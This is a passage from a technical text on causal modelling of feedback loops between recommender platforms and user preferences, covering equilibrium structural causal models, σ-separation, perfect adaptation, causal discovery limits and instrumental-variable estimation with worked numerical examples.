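The analyst must also record which variable's rate of change each equation described. Without the derivatives, 0 = aE + U_P − P only relates P to E and doesn't show whether do(E = e) should remove it. Someone who removes it by mistake is left with the exposure equation, e = bP + cZ + U_E, and would conclude that raising exposure by one unit raises preference by 1/0.9 = 1.11, when the correct answer is 0.4. Mooij and colleagues prevent this mistake by labelling each equilibrium equation with its variable, so that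 an intervention on E replaces the right one.

Their construction needs three conditions:

- The system has one equilibrium and reaches it from every starting point.
- The same is true of the system after the intervention of interest.
- For each variable, if an experimenter holds its direct causes fixed (and possibly other variables too), everything left free settles to one equilibrium.

Under these conditions, replacing an equation in the SCM gives the same answer as intervening on the real process and waiting for it to settle. The continuous version of the running example meets them whenever ab is below 1, even at strongly negative gains that would be unstable in weekly rounds. At a gain of −3, for example, a platform that adjusts continuously would settle, but one that updates weekly would overshoot by three times the original error.

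A classic model of predators and prey fails the first condition. The numbers of wolves and rabbits have an equilibrium at which both species survive, but they circle around it forever. The third condition can fail in quite ordinary software. Imagine an app that tries to get each user to open it on five days a week. If D is the number of days and N the number of weekly notifications, let

D = 0.2N + U

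and let the app change N each week by 2(5 − D). The loop has one equilibrium and is stable. A user with U = 3 ends up with 10 notifications a week, and a less interested user with U = 1 ends up with 20. Now suppose the user sets a screen-time limit that holds D at 4. The app adds two notifications every week and never stops, so the intervened system has no equilibrium. The equilibrium equation for N is 5 − D = 0, which doesn't contain N and so cannot determine it once D is fixed.

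Once the loop has settled, both users open the app on five days a week, so the variable the app controls contains no information about their interest. An analyst would have to look at the notifications to learn about it. *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding* (Desai, Parimi and Singh, 2026) proves a general version of this result for engineered controllers that keep adjusting until they hit a target. It also proves that the settling point does not depend on how strongly the controller adjusts. Replacing the 2 in the notification rule with 1 would change how fast the app reaches 10 or 20 notifications, but not those numbers.

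The 2013 construction has no noise. Bongers and Mooij (2018), in *From Random Differential Equations to Structural Causal Models*, extend it to systems with random starting points, coefficients and disturbances, provided these systems converge. They also drop the requirement that a system have a single equilibrium, which they consider too strong because many systems have several.

### Several equilibria

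A feedback loop with saturation can easily have more than one equilibrium. Replace the running example with

P = tanh(1.5E)

E = P

where P runs from −1 (strong dislike) to 1 (strong liking), and tanh is an S-shaped function that is steep near zero and levels off at −1 and 1. The platform simply matches exposure to preference, with negative values of E meaning less of the topic than average.

There are three solutions: 0, about 0.86 and about −0.86. The slope of tanh(1.5P) at each solution determines whether it is stable. At 0 the slope is 1.5, so each round enlarges a small disturbance by half. At the other two the slope is 0.39, so small disturbances shrink. A user who starts at 0.1 moves to 0.15, 0.22, 0.32, 0.44 and 0.58, and is at 0.85 after ten rounds. A user who starts at −0.1 goes through the same values with a minus sign, so two users who start with almost the same taste approach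 opposite nonzero solutions.

The SCM cannot predict which equilibrium a user reaches, because it contains no starting point. It is compatible with a population entirely at 0.86, one entirely at −0.86, or any mixture. Two clusters in platform data could therefore come from small initial differences, such as what the homepage happened to show new users in their first week, but an analyst might infer that there are two kinds of people.

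Temporary pushes can also have permanent effects. Suppose a user has settled at −0.86 and the platform then adds 0.2 to exposure in every round. If the platform stops after eight rounds, preference has risen to −0.16 and then falls back to −0.86. If it stops after nine, preference has reached 0.07 and continues to rise to 0.86. Adding one round to an eight-round study of this push would therefore change its finding from no lasting effect to a very large one.

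### Switching an input on and off

This difference gives a test. In a uniquely solvable model, settled preference is a function of the current input and the noise, P = g(Z, U). It is g(0, U) before a push and moves to g(1, U) during the push. Once the push ends and the loop settles again, it must return to g(0, U), provided that the noise has not changed and the loop keeps no record of the push. A uniquely solvable model without memory therefore predicts that switching an input off undoes the effect of switching it on. In the running example, preference rises by 0.625 and then falls by 0.625.

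If preference does not return to its earlier level, at least one assumption is wrong. The loop may have several equilibria, or it may store something, such as the accounts a user followed during the push. Deleting those follows tests whether they were responsible. The user's circumstances may also have changed for unrelated reasons, which a randomised control group would reveal. Or tastes may change slowly, as in the previous section, which waiting longer can help to exclude. An experiment on the feed of the social network X, described in a later section, found that switching the algorithm on and switching it off did not have opposite effects.

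A preference that does return is weaker evidence, because the push may have been too small or too short. In the tanh loop, a constant push of 0.1 moves a user from −0.86 to only about −0.75 however long it lasts, and the user returns when it ends. The lower equilibrium disappears only if the push is larger than about 0.14. The test is informative only if the push is at least as large and as long as the change the platform is considering.

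### Constraints instead of one equation per variable

For some systems, no SCM can represent how the equilibrium depends on the starting state. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (Blom, Bongers and Mooij, 2018) gives the example of an enzyme reaction. Enzyme molecules switch between a free and a bound state, but their total number never changes, so the equilibrium depends on how much enzyme there was at the start. The paper proves that no SCM for this reaction gives the right equilibrium under every intervention.

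A similar problem arises when users move between two versions of a feed. Suppose that each month 10 percent of users on an algorithmic feed switch to a chronological one, and 30 percent of users on the chronological feed switch back. Let A and C be the numbers of users, in millions, on the algorithmic and chronological feeds. The flows balance when 0.1A = 0.3C, or A = 3C. If the platform starts with 4 million users, it settles with 3 million on the algorithmic feed and 1 million on the chronological one. If it starts with 8 million, it settles with 6 million and 2 million.

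An SCM needs one equation for A and one for C. The equations A = 3C and C = 4 − A have the right solution. If the company holds the chronological feed at 2 million by recruiting or removing users, the first equation correctly gives A = 6. But if the company instead holds the algorithmic feed at 6 million, the second equation gives C = −2, when in reality C would settle at 2 million. Solving the first equation for C and the second for A gives the wrong answer for the first intervention. Using A = 3C for both variables gives the right answer for both interventions but leaves the total undetermined when nobody intervenes.

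Blom and colleagues therefore propose *causal constraints models* (CCMs). A CCM is a list of constraints, each with the interventions under which it still applies. The feed example needs two:

- A = 3C, which applies unless somebody sets both numbers
- A + C = 4, which applies only if nobody sets either number

These give the right answer in all three cases. For the tanh loop, one could add the constraint that preference keeps its initial sign, which applies only if nobody pushes the user. CCMs also avoid a problem with physical laws, which *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* illustrates with the law relating a gas's pressure, volume and temperature. An SCM has to include this law more than once and can permit interventions that break it, whereas a CCM includes it once and has no solution if an intervention sets an impossible combination of values.

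The disadvantage is that a CCM, unlike an SCM, doesn't come with a causal graph, so the usual graphical methods aren't available. For a recommender, it may be simpler to add the stored quantity to the model as a variable. If follows are the stored quantity, for instance, an analyst can condition on the number of followed accounts and treat the rest of the loop as an ordinary SCM, at least while follows barely change.

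### Fluctuations around the equilibrium

So far each user's noise has stayed constant. If it changes from round to round, because of moods, holidays or news, the user's preference keeps moving around its equilibrium. Desai and colleagues treat where a loop settles separately from whether it settles and how much it fluctuates. If the loop has a unique equilibrium, one can replace it in a larger model with a function from its inputs to its settled outputs, a step they call *condensation*. Describing the fluctuations also requires the loop to be stable.

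A stable linear system provably has a unique equilibrium, but a linear system can have a unique equilibrium without being stable, as the loop with a = 1.25 does. In nonlinear systems, stability does not guarantee a unique equilibrium. The tanh loop, for example, has two stable equilibria.

Their more surprising result is that fluctuations can grow without limit while the equilibrium barely changes. The table shows this for the running example with a = 0.4, c = 1 and fresh noise of variance 1 in both equations every round. The variance of preference is then (1 + a²)/(1 − (ab)²). A negative b represents a platform that shows people less of what they like, perhaps to keep their feeds varied.

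| b | Loop gain | Equilibrium effect of a unit push | Variance of preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.625 | 1.33 |
| 2.475 | 0.99 | 40 | 58.3 |
| −1.25 | −0.5 | 0.267 | 1.55 |
| −2.475 | −0.99 | 0.201 | 58.3 |

As the gain approaches 1, both the equilibrium effect and the variance grow without bound, so an equilibrium model gives some warning. As the gain approaches −1, the variance grows just as much, but the equilibrium effect stays near 0.2. Here the platform overcorrects, so a user who watches a lot of cooking one week gets almost none the next and too much the week after, and these swings die down slowly. An analyst who looked only at equilibrium effects would conclude that the stronger diversity rule had slightly reduced the influence of exposure on preference. Desai and colleagues find the same pattern in a simple digital controller, where the variance rises from 1.33 to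 50.3 as the controller reacts more strongly.

Long-run averages can also hide the problem. In one of their examples, a loop without damping swings between 0 and 1 forever, but its average over time is 0.5, exactly the value the equilibrium model gives. A monthly average that matches a model's equilibrium is therefore poor evidence that the loop is stable.

Rising variance can give early warning that a loop is about to become unstable, but covariance may barely change. As damping fell in a loop of two variables, the variance of one rose from 0.667 to 75.0, while the covariance between them only moved from −0.083 to −0.125. The covariance changed little because the two variables were swinging out of step. A platform that tracked only the covariance between exposure and preference could therefore miss the warning.

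A loop that recovers quickly can also be noisy. Desai and colleagues compare two pairs of variables in which disturbances decay at the same rate. In the first pair, the variables don't affect each other, and each has a variance of 0.5. In the second, one variable strongly affects the other, whose variance is 25.5.

The framework also gives a way to decide when we can treat a loop as settled while modelling a slower process around it. For example, a recommender might adjust to users every day while a policy team changes its rules every few months based on the results. In a model of a line of vehicles, treating the lower loops as settled predicted the supervising system's speed of response to within 1 percent when that system was 5 times slower than those loops. Predicting its fluctuations to within 10 percent required it to be about 76 times slower. By analogy, a policy team might correctly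 predict how quickly its changes take effect but badly misjudge how much the results will vary from quarter to quarter.

The proofs cover linear systems with noise that is independent from moment to moment, and the applications are power converters and vehicles. Moods and news cycles last for days, so noise from them would not be independent and the numerical results would change. But the warning about overcorrection should still apply to any platform that reacts to its users in discrete rounds.

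### Whether equilibrium models leave out too much

Some researchers object to equilibrium models in principle. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* argues that in physical systems where effects take time to travel, a cycle among variables at a single instant appears only because the model leaves out time. Equilibrium models also omit how long a loop takes to settle and what happens before it does. The notification example has the same equilibrium whether the app reaches it in two weeks or two years, and a teenager who sees six weeks of extreme dieting videos may come to harm before the feed settles on something else.

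The order of operations also matters. Desai and colleagues cite work by Dash from 2005 showing that deriving an equilibrium model and then intervening on it can give a different result from intervening on the process and letting it settle. This happens in the two-feed example, because the equation C = 4 − A is correct at equilibrium but wrong as soon as the company sets A.

Defenders of equilibrium models accept much of this. Mooij and colleagues acknowledge that their construction discards the speed of convergence, and consider a dynamic model the most natural choice when researchers have data over time. But if researchers have only one snapshot of each user, the data cannot determine all of a dynamic model's parameters. Bongers and Mooij add that data at a fine enough time scale can be expensive or impossible to collect. And if some relevant processes are unobserved, there may be no differential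 equation that involves only the observed ones. An equilibrium model needs only the settled distribution of the hidden causes, not an account of how they change. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* itself accepts equilibrium models at a coarser level of description.

The argument from missing data is much stronger for outside researchers than for platforms. An academic may have only a survey of 5,000 people, while the platform has a timestamp for every view. A company that wants to know how a change will affect its users over the next month has little reason to use an equilibrium model. An equilibrium model may be the better choice for predicting where users will be in two years, even with full logs, because small errors in a dynamic model can accumulate over hundreds of rounds. How much to trust the equilibrium prediction still depends on how strong the evidence is that the loop settles.

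Some loops settle into a repeating pattern instead of a fixed state. For example, a feed may keep alternating between weekday and weekend content. *From Deterministic ODEs to Dynamic Structural Causal Models (2016)* extends SCMs to systems that do not converge to an equilibrium, keeping the notion of an intervention while allowing long-run behaviour to vary over time.

### Tests to run before using an equilibrium model

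1. **Solve the equations.** For a linear model, check that the matrix has an inverse and is not close to losing it. For a nonlinear model, run a numerical solver from many starting points and see whether it finds different solutions.
2. **Solve them again after each intervention of interest.** Replace the intervened variable's equation with a constant. Pay particular attention to rules that adjust until they hit a target, since fixing the target variable can leave them without an equilibrium.
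3. **Check stability at each solution.** In a loop of two variables that runs in rounds, the gain must be between −1 and 1. With more variables, every eigenvalue of the update matrix must have a size below 1. If the gain is an estimate, check that its whole confidence interval lies in this range.
4. **Give a random group of users a brief push and follow them for several rounds.** The difference from the control group should shrink. If it alternates between positive and negative, the platform is overcorrecting.
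5. **Switch a longer push on and then off.** Use the size and duration of the change under consideration, and record follows, saved notes and other stored state at both ends.
6. **Compare different starting points.** Randomly assign new users to different initial feeds, then treat them identically. If the groups remain apart, there may be several equilibria.
7. **Track the variance within users as well as the average.** Growing swings around a steady average suggest that the loop is losing stability.

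## Reading independence and causal effects from a graph with cycles

Once a loop has passed these tests, its graph also shows which variables in a log should be independent of each other and which comparisons in the log measure causal effects. The standard rules for reading both from a graph assume it is acyclic, and some fail when there is a cycle.

### How d-separation works and where it fails

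The standard rule for independence is *d-separation*, which depends on the paths between two variables. A path may follow arrows in either direction, and a variable on it is a *collider* if the arrows on both sides point into it. Holding a variable fixed means comparing only users who have the same value of it. Holding a non-collider fixed closes the path. A collider closes the path unless it or one of its effects is held fixed. Two variables are d-separated if every path between them is closed, and in an acyclic model they are then independent.

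In the earlier chess example, being a fan affects both recommendation and watching, so comparing only fans closes that path between the two. For an example of a collider, suppose a cooking video appears on a user's homepage if the user likes cooking or if a campaign promotes it there, and that taste and campaign are independent across all users. But among users who received the video, those who dislike cooking must all have been in the campaign.

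Now add a user trait T to the preference equation of the running example, and let Z be the campaign:

P = 0.4E + T + U_P

E = 0.9P + Z + U_E

T and Z are independent, with variance 1. Two paths connect them, T → P → E ← Z and T → P ← E ← Z. Each contains a collider, so T and Z are d-separated if the analyst holds nothing fixed. Holding only P fixed opens the second path, and T and Z then have a correlation of −0.24. Holding both P and E fixed closes both paths, because each contains a fixed variable that is not a collider. The rule therefore implies that T and Z are independent given P and E, and in this model they are. P − 0.4E equals T + U_P, and E − 0.9P equals Z + U_E, so knowing P and E is equivalent to knowing these two sums, which are independent of each other.

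Claassen and Mooij (2023), in *Establishing Markov Equivalence in Cyclic Directed Graphs*, give a nonlinear model with the same graph in which the rule fails:

P = TE + U_P

E = ZP + U_E

T now measures how strongly exposure influences the user, and Z measures how closely the campaign ties the feed to the user's preference. The loop gain is TZ, so it differs between users. All four inputs are independent normal variables, but T and Z are dependent given P and E.

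A simpler version shows why. Let T and Z each be 0 or 0.9 with equal probability, which also keeps every user's gain below 1. Users with T = Z = 0.9 have a gain of 0.81, and the feedback spreads their preferences and exposures over a much wider range. Their density near P = 0 and E = 0 is therefore only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 times that of each of the other three groups. Near that point, half of the users with T = 0 have Z = 0.9, compared with only 16 percent of those with T = 0.9. An analyst who held preference and exposure fixed might conclude that a campaign assigned by lottery had depended on a trait of the users.

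*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the general form of this density factor. The factor is always 1 in an acyclic model. In a linear loop it is |1 − ab|, which is the same for every user and so cancels out of the comparison.

### σ-separation and acyclification

The replacement rule, *σ-separation*, depends on the graph's *strongly connected components*, which are sets of variables that all affect one another, directly or indirectly. P and E form one component, while T and Z are each a component on their own. Under this rule, holding a non-collider fixed closes a path only if the non-collider has an arrow on that path pointing to a variable in a different component.

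On the path T → P → E ← Z, the arrow out of P leads to E in the same component, so holding P fixed no longer closes the path. Holding E fixed opens the collider. T and Z are therefore not σ-separated given P and E, so the rule doesn't imply that they are independent. They are still σ-separated when the analyst holds nothing fixed.

σ-separation is a valid guide to independence whenever each component's equations are uniquely solvable. d-separation implies more independences but needs stronger assumptions. Claassen and Mooij list three cases in which it is valid:

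- The graph is acyclic.
- All variables are discrete, and the equations are uniquely solvable for every set of variables that includes all its own causes.
- The equations are linear, and every variable has its own noise, with a joint density.

Preferences saturate and a feed has limited space, so a real loop is unlikely to be exactly linear. σ-separation is therefore the safer choice for analysing a platform's log.

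One can also turn the cyclic graph into an acyclic one and keep using d-separation. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (Mooij and Claassen, 2020) defines this *acyclification* in two steps. The first step copies every arrow that enters a loop from outside so that it points to every variable in the loop. The second replaces the arrows inside the loop with acyclic connections between every pair of its variables. These can be one-way arrows or double-headed ones, which stand for a hidden common cause.

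For the example, this gives T → P, T → E, Z → P, Z → E and P ↔ E. P is now a collider between T and Z, so d-separation on the new graph correctly doesn't imply that T and Z are independent given P. But the new graph is only for reading independence. Its arrow T → E does not mean that the trait affects exposure directly, and the graph no longer shows that preference and exposure affect each other.

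### Adjustment and the do-calculus

The *do-calculus* is a set of three rules for turning a question about an intervention into one that a log can answer. Forré and Mooij (2019), in *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias*, prove that all three hold with cycles if σ-separation takes the place of d-separation. They add a node I_X to the graph, with an arrow into X, to represent an experimenter who may set X. With S for the variables held fixed, the rules are:

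- P(Y | X, S) = P(Y | S) if S σ-separates Y from X.
- P(Y | do(X), S) = P(Y | X, S) if X and S together σ-separate Y from I_X.
- P(Y | do(X), S) = P(Y | S) if S σ-separates Y from I_X.

*Backdoor adjustment* can also be used on graphs with cycles. It compares users with different X but the same S, then averages over the distribution of S. This is valid if setting X does not affect S, and if X and S together σ-separate Y from I_X.

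For the randomised push, the paths from I_Z to preference start with I_Z → Z → E. Holding Z fixed closes them, because the arrow out of Z enters a different component. The second rule then applies, so the difference in preference between users who received the push and those who did not is the push's causal effect.

For exposure, the graph contains the path I_E → E ← P. The analyst has to hold E fixed, which opens the path at this collider, and no other variable on the path could block it. So no adjustment gives the effect of exposure on preference, however many traits the log records. In the running example, regressing preference on exposure gives a slope of 0.60, but the direct effect is 0.4. Adjusting for Z moves the slope further from the direct effect, to 0.72, because it removes the variation in exposure that the lottery produced.

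Forré and Mooij also extend the *ID algorithm*, which searches systematically for a formula that computes an effect from observational data. They don't claim that their version is complete, so an effect may be identifiable even when the algorithm fails to find a formula.

### Leaving variables out of a loop

A model of a platform always omits some variables. *Marginalising* a variable means solving its equation and substituting the result into the others. In the running example, marginalising exposure and solving for P as in the previous section gives P = 0.625Z + 0.625U_E + 1.56U_P. The new graph has an arrow from Z to P and no cycle, and it correctly predicts the effect of the push. An acyclic graph of a platform is therefore compatible with a feedback loop involving the variables it omits. However, the smaller model cannot represent an intervention on exposure, and the single number 0.625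 is not enough to recover a and b.

Bongers and colleagues prove that marginalising out some variables preserves the distributions of the others, both in the log and after any intervention on them, if the equations for the omitted variables have a unique solution given the rest. It also preserves σ-separation among the remaining variables. The notification app from the previous section does not meet the uniqueness condition, because its equilibrium equation for notifications does not contain notifications. A model that omitted notifications would wrongly give the app an equilibrium when a screen-time limit holds usage at four days.

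The same feature can leave an arrow without a causal meaning. Bongers and colleagues call one variable a *direct cause* of another if the second's distribution changes when an experimenter changes the first and holds everything else fixed. In the app, usage affects notifications, so the graph has an arrow from usage to notifications. But notifications have no equilibrium distribution when usage is held at four days or at six, so there are no distributions to compare.

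An arrow can also leave the distribution across users unchanged if the changes in individuals cancel out, as in the earlier example of users swapping opinions. But if two variables have no arrow between them, neither directly affects the other, as long as each variable has a unique solution given the others.

### Perfect adaptation

The most serious trap for a platform analyst is a system that hides a real effect by compensating for it. The notification app does this. D and N are again the weekly days of use and notifications, T is the user's taste for the app, and the company now varies the target G at random between users:

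D = 0.2N + T

N changes each week by 2(G − D)

At equilibrium, D = G and N = 5(G − T). Taste raises usage one for one in the first equation, but equilibrium usage does not depend on taste. This is *perfect adaptation*, the subject of *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems* (2021).

Suppose an analyst runs the PC algorithm, a standard discovery method for acyclic graphs, on a log of taste (T), usage (D) and notifications (N). Taste and usage are independent, and both are related to notifications, so the algorithm would return T → N ← D. This graph omits the real arrows from taste to usage and from notifications to usage. It adds an arrow from taste to notifications, although taste affects notifications only through usage. It includes the real arrow from usage to notifications, but the effect estimated from the log would have the wrong sign. The app responds to extra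 usage by sending fewer notifications, but among users with the same taste, those with higher usage receive more because their targets are higher.

The algorithm fails because it assumes *faithfulness*, meaning that any independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph. In most settings an exact cancellation would be a coincidence, but here engineers built the system to cancel the effect. Imperfect control causes nearly the same problem. If the app instead sends N = 45(5 − D) notifications, an extra unit of taste adds 0.1 days of equilibrium usage rather than 1, and this effect could easily go undetected in a small sample.

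Simon's causal ordering, the procedure that solves the smallest self-contained group of equations first, helps explain the result. The equation D = G determines usage by itself, and D = 0.2N + T then determines notifications, so the ordering is G → D → N ← T. It correctly predicts that a change in taste will alter notifications but not usage. If an engineer stops the adjustment and sends everyone ten notifications, D = G no longer holds but the other equation does. A user with T = 3 then opens the app on five days and a user with T = 1 on three, so taste affects usage again. Sending more notifications would also raise usage, even though the ordering has no path from N to D.

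Blom, van Diepen and Mooij (2020), in *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations*, analyse the same pattern in a bathtub with a running tap. A wider drain lets water out faster at first. The water level then falls until outflow equals inflow again, so drain size affects the equilibrium level but not the equilibrium outflow. They show that the PC algorithm's output has no straightforward causal interpretation for such data. They address this by giving equations their own nodes in the graph, so an intervention must specify which equation it changes. For example, moving the bathtub to the moon changes only the equation that links pressure to water level, and their graph correctly implies that only the level can change.

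For the app, the analyst therefore needs to identify which equation a proposed change would replace. "Change the number of notifications" is ambiguous until they know whether the automatic adjustment will keep running.

### What discovery algorithms can recover

Even without adaptation, we can infer little about the direction of causation from preference and exposure alone. Bongers and colleagues show that a linear loop with normal noise has the same observational distribution as suitable one-way models. With the push switched off, the running example produces the same distribution of data as a model in which preference affects exposure with a coefficient of 1.12 and exposure has no effect on preference.

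Adding more variables helps somewhat. The *Fast Causal Inference* (FCI) algorithm infers causal relations from conditional independences and allows for hidden common causes. Its designers intended it for acyclic systems, but Mooij and Claassen prove that its output is also correct for systems with loops if the model is simple and the data satisfy a version of faithfulness based on σ-separation. FCI can handle hundreds or thousands of variables when the graph is sparse, whereas an earlier method designed for cycles could handle only five to seven.

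FCI can show that some variables affect others, that some pairs have no hidden common cause, and that certain cycles are absent. It cannot confirm that a cycle is present, because it always joins variables in the same loop with an edge without a direction, which is also compatible with a one-way effect or a hidden common cause. The proof also assumes no selection bias in the data, which is hard to justify for a log that contains responses only to what the system showed.

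In a linear model, by contrast, the independences can reveal a loop. In the first example of this section, the trait T and the campaign Z are independent when the analyst holds nothing fixed, dependent given preference alone or exposure alone, and independent given both. No acyclic graph produces all four relations without an exact cancellation, but two cyclic graphs do. One is the true graph, and in the other the trait affects exposure and the campaign affects preference.

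Solving the preference equation for exposure and the exposure equation for preference produces the second graph, with coefficients 1/0.4 and 1/0.9 and a loop gain of 1/0.36 = 2.78. A loop with a gain above 1 does not settle over successive rounds, so an analyst who knows that this loop does settle can reject the second graph.

Ni reviews several further sources of information:

- **Non-normal noise.** Lacerda and colleagues showed in 2008 that linear loops with independent, non-normal noise leave only a few candidate models, which are rearrangements of one another. If no two cycles share a variable, stability selects one of them. If cycles overlap, stability may not be enough.
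- **Instruments.** For overlapping cycles with non-normal noise, it is enough that every cycle contains a variable with its own known instrument. With normal noise and hidden common causes, one set of sufficient conditions requires an instrument for every variable. The running example has one only for exposure.
- **Nonlinearity.** Two variables with normal noise and nonlinear effects usually determine the graph if the feedback is weak enough. That proof does not extend to larger systems.

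These results all depend on how the noise behaves, and most assume that each user's noise stays constant while the loop settles. Suppose instead that moods and news change every round, and that preference and exposure each update from the other's previous value. With the push off, the correlation between preference and exposure in a snapshot is exactly zero, compared with 0.90 when the noise is constant. An algorithm that relies on correlations would treat them as unrelated, although both arrows are as strong as before.

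With platform data, discovery algorithms are better for suggesting experiments than for deciding whether a recommender changes its users. The methods that can determine the direction of effects in a loop need assumptions about noise or instruments that researchers cannot establish from logs alone.

### Which adjustments to a platform log are licensed

Adjusting for a variable can bias the estimate from even a good experiment. In the running example, the random push raises preference by 0.625. If the analyst holds exposure fixed, perhaps intending only to control for how much people saw, the push appears to lower preference by 0.50. This happens because, among users with the same exposure, those who received the push needed less preference to reach that level.

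The table applies σ-separation to this and other cases. Cookbook purchases stand for any outcome that the loop affects but that does not feed back into it.

| Effect wanted | Hold fixed | Licensed? |
|---|---|---|
| Random push on preference | Nothing | Yes |
| Random push on preference | Exposure | No |
| Campaign aimed at certain ages, on preference | Age | Yes, if the targeting used nothing else related to preference |
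| Exposure on preference | Any recorded traits | No |
| Exposure on purchases, with preference unchanged | Preference, and traits that affect both the loop and purchases | Yes, if the log measures all of these |
| Exposure on purchases, including through preference | Preference | No, because this removes part of the effect |

Forré and Mooij's formula can also correct for some kinds of missing data. Suppose a log covers only users who stay logged in, and whether they do depends only on age. The analyst can estimate the effect of the push within each age group, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of all users. If people log out because they have come to dislike the videos, this correction fails, because the outcome then affects who is in the log.

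Detailed timing data can justify a comparison that a cyclic graph rules out. If the log records the order of exposures and responses, the analyst can unroll the loop and adjust for whatever determined each exposure. Krauth and colleagues do this by adjusting for the recommender's predictions. The records must be spaced more closely than the loop's updates, so monthly totals are not enough for a feed that adapts every day.

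## Estimating how strongly the system and its users affect each other

To measure either coefficient, a or b, an analyst needs variation that comes from outside the loop. Most platform logs contain no randomized changes, and an ordinary regression on such a log estimates neither one.

### What a regression on the log measures

Suppose the platform has never used the push, so Z is absent from the running example and users differ only in their noise terms. Solving the two equations gives

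P = (U_P + aU_E)/(1 − ab)

E = (bU_P + U_E)/(1 − ab)

The slope from regressing preference on exposure is the covariance of P and E divided by the variance of E. Since the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance is (a + b)/(1 − ab)² and the variance is (1 + b²)/(1 − ab)². The denominators cancel, leaving

slope = (a + b)/(1 + b²) = 1.3/1.81 = 0.718

The direct effect is only 0.4. The slope is higher because users who already like cooking receive more cooking videos, which makes exposure correlated with U_P. This is *simultaneity bias*, the problem Haavelmo described for markets, and a larger sample does not reduce it. If exposure had no effect on preference, the slope would still be 0.497.

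The slope is a weighted average of a and 1/b, the slopes of the two equations when plotted with preference on the vertical axis. In the running example, a = 0.4 gets 55 percent of the weight and 1/b = 1.11 gets 45 percent. The slope gets closer to a as exposure varies more for reasons unrelated to preference. For instance, if U_E had a variance of 10, the slope would be 0.453.

Now let b = −0.9, so that the platform shows less cooking to those who want more. The slope becomes (0.4 − 0.9)/1.81 = −0.276. Exposure still raises every user's preference, but the users who see the most cooking videos are mostly those who like cooking least. An analyst could easily conclude that cooking videos make people like cooking less.

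| Quantity | Question it answers | b = 0.9 | b = 0 | b = −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope in the log | How much stronger is the preference of a user who happens to have one more unit of exposure? | 0.718 | 0.4 | −0.276 |
| Direct effect, a | How much would preference change if somebody set exposure one unit higher and held it there? | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Equilibrium effect, ac/(1 − ab) | How much would preference change after a lasting push of one unit, once the loop has responded? | 0.625 | 0.4 | 0.294 |

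The slope is the right number for guessing a user's tastes from their feed, as an advertiser might want to do, but it can't be used to predict the result of changing the feed unless b is zero.

Desai and colleagues give an example of the same reversal in a continuously fluctuating loop of two variables. Raising the first variable by one unit and holding it there raises the second by one unit, but a regression fitted to the loop's ordinary fluctuations gives a coefficient of −0.125.

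### Using the random push as an instrument

With the push switched on, take the covariance of each side of the preference equation with Z:

cov(P, Z) = a cov(E, Z) + cov(U_P, Z)

The last term is zero because a lottery determines Z. Therefore

a = cov(P, Z)/cov(E, Z)

In the running example, a one-unit push to exposure raises preference by 0.625 and exposure by 1.5625. The rise in preference is the equilibrium effect, and dividing it by the rise in exposure gives the direct effect, 0.4. A single experiment therefore gives both effects.

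This derivation does not use the exposure equation, so it holds whether or not exposure depends on preference, and however complicated the recommender is. Feedback multiplies the changes in preference and exposure by the same factor, 1/(1 − ab), which cancels in their ratio. The graph can be cyclic, but the loop must have an equilibrium and reach it.

In Desai and colleagues' loop, using a slowly varying random signal added to the first variable as an instrument gives an estimate of 0.990, close to the true effect of 1. Ordinary regression on the same data gives 0.035. The instrumental estimate is slightly low because the signal keeps changing and the loop lags behind it.

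The lag matters more on a platform that updates in rounds. One round after the push begins, preference has risen by 0.4 and exposure by 1.36, so dividing the rise in preference by the rise in exposure gives 0.29. The analyst should either wait for the loop to settle or divide the rise in preference by how much exposure had risen one round earlier, which gives 0.4 in every round.

The push does not identify b in the same way, because Z enters the exposure equation directly. When exposure rises, part of the rise is the push itself and part is the platform's response to the stronger preference. There are three ways to separate them:

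- **A second instrument.** Let W be something random that affects preference and reaches exposure only through preference, such as free cooking lessons that a charity awards by lottery. Then b = cov(E, W)/cov(P, W). This fails if the platform finds out who attended, perhaps from advertising data, and adjusts their feeds.
- **A push of known size.** If the engineers know that the push adds exactly one unit before any feedback, a final rise of 1.5625 implies that 1 − ab = 1/1.5625 = 0.64. The loop gain is then 0.36, and dividing by a gives b = 0.9.
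- **Independent noise.** Once a is known, P − aE equals U_P, which can itself serve as an instrument for preference in the exposure equation. This requires U_P and U_E to be uncorrelated. A popular baking programme on television would probably violate this, since it makes people keener on baking and also leads creators to upload more baking videos. With a correlation of 0.3 between the noise terms, the estimate of b would be 1.07. The estimate of a would still be correct.

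### How the assumptions fail on a platform

**The push may also affect preference by a route other than exposure.** For example, the platform might put the extra videos under a banner announcing a celebrity cooking week, and the banner alone might interest people in cooking. If the push raises preference directly by k units, the ratio of the rise in preference to the rise in exposure becomes (ac + k)/(c + bk). With k = 0.1, this is 0.46 rather than 0.4. The rise in preference is still a correct estimate of the whole campaign's effect, but the ratio no longer isolates the effect of exposure.

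**The push may be weak.** With Z scaled to variance 1, the standard error of the ratio with n users is about (1 − ab)/(c√n). For 10,000 users, that is 0.006 when c = 1 and 0.13 when c = 0.05, so a push one-twentieth as strong needs 400 times as many users for the same precision. A weak push also makes the first problem worse. With c = 0.1 and k = 0.1, the ratio is 0.74. If the push has no effect on exposure, the estimates scatter widely around 0.718, the misleading slope from the log.

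A platform's own controls can weaken an experiment that inserts extra cooking videos into a feed. If a controller enforces a quota for cooking, it will remove other cooking videos until the insertions have no net effect on exposure, which is the perfect adaptation described in the previous section. The analyst should therefore check how much total exposure changed, not how many videos the experiment inserted.

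**Users may influence one another.** If the shared model learns from the users who received the push, it may show more cooking to everyone. The ratio still gives *a* if other people affect a user's preference only through that user's exposure, but not if users also talk to their friends about cooking. Either way, the difference in preference between the groups no longer gives the effect of pushing everyone (see the section on experiments).

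If users differ in how strongly they respond, the ratio is a weighted average of their direct effects, with the most weight on users whose exposure the push changes most. In a loop with positive feedback, these tend to be the most responsive users. Suppose a is 0.2 for half the users and 0.8 for the other half, with b = 0.9 for everyone. The average direct effect is 0.5, but the ratio is 0.65.

### How many instruments a model needs

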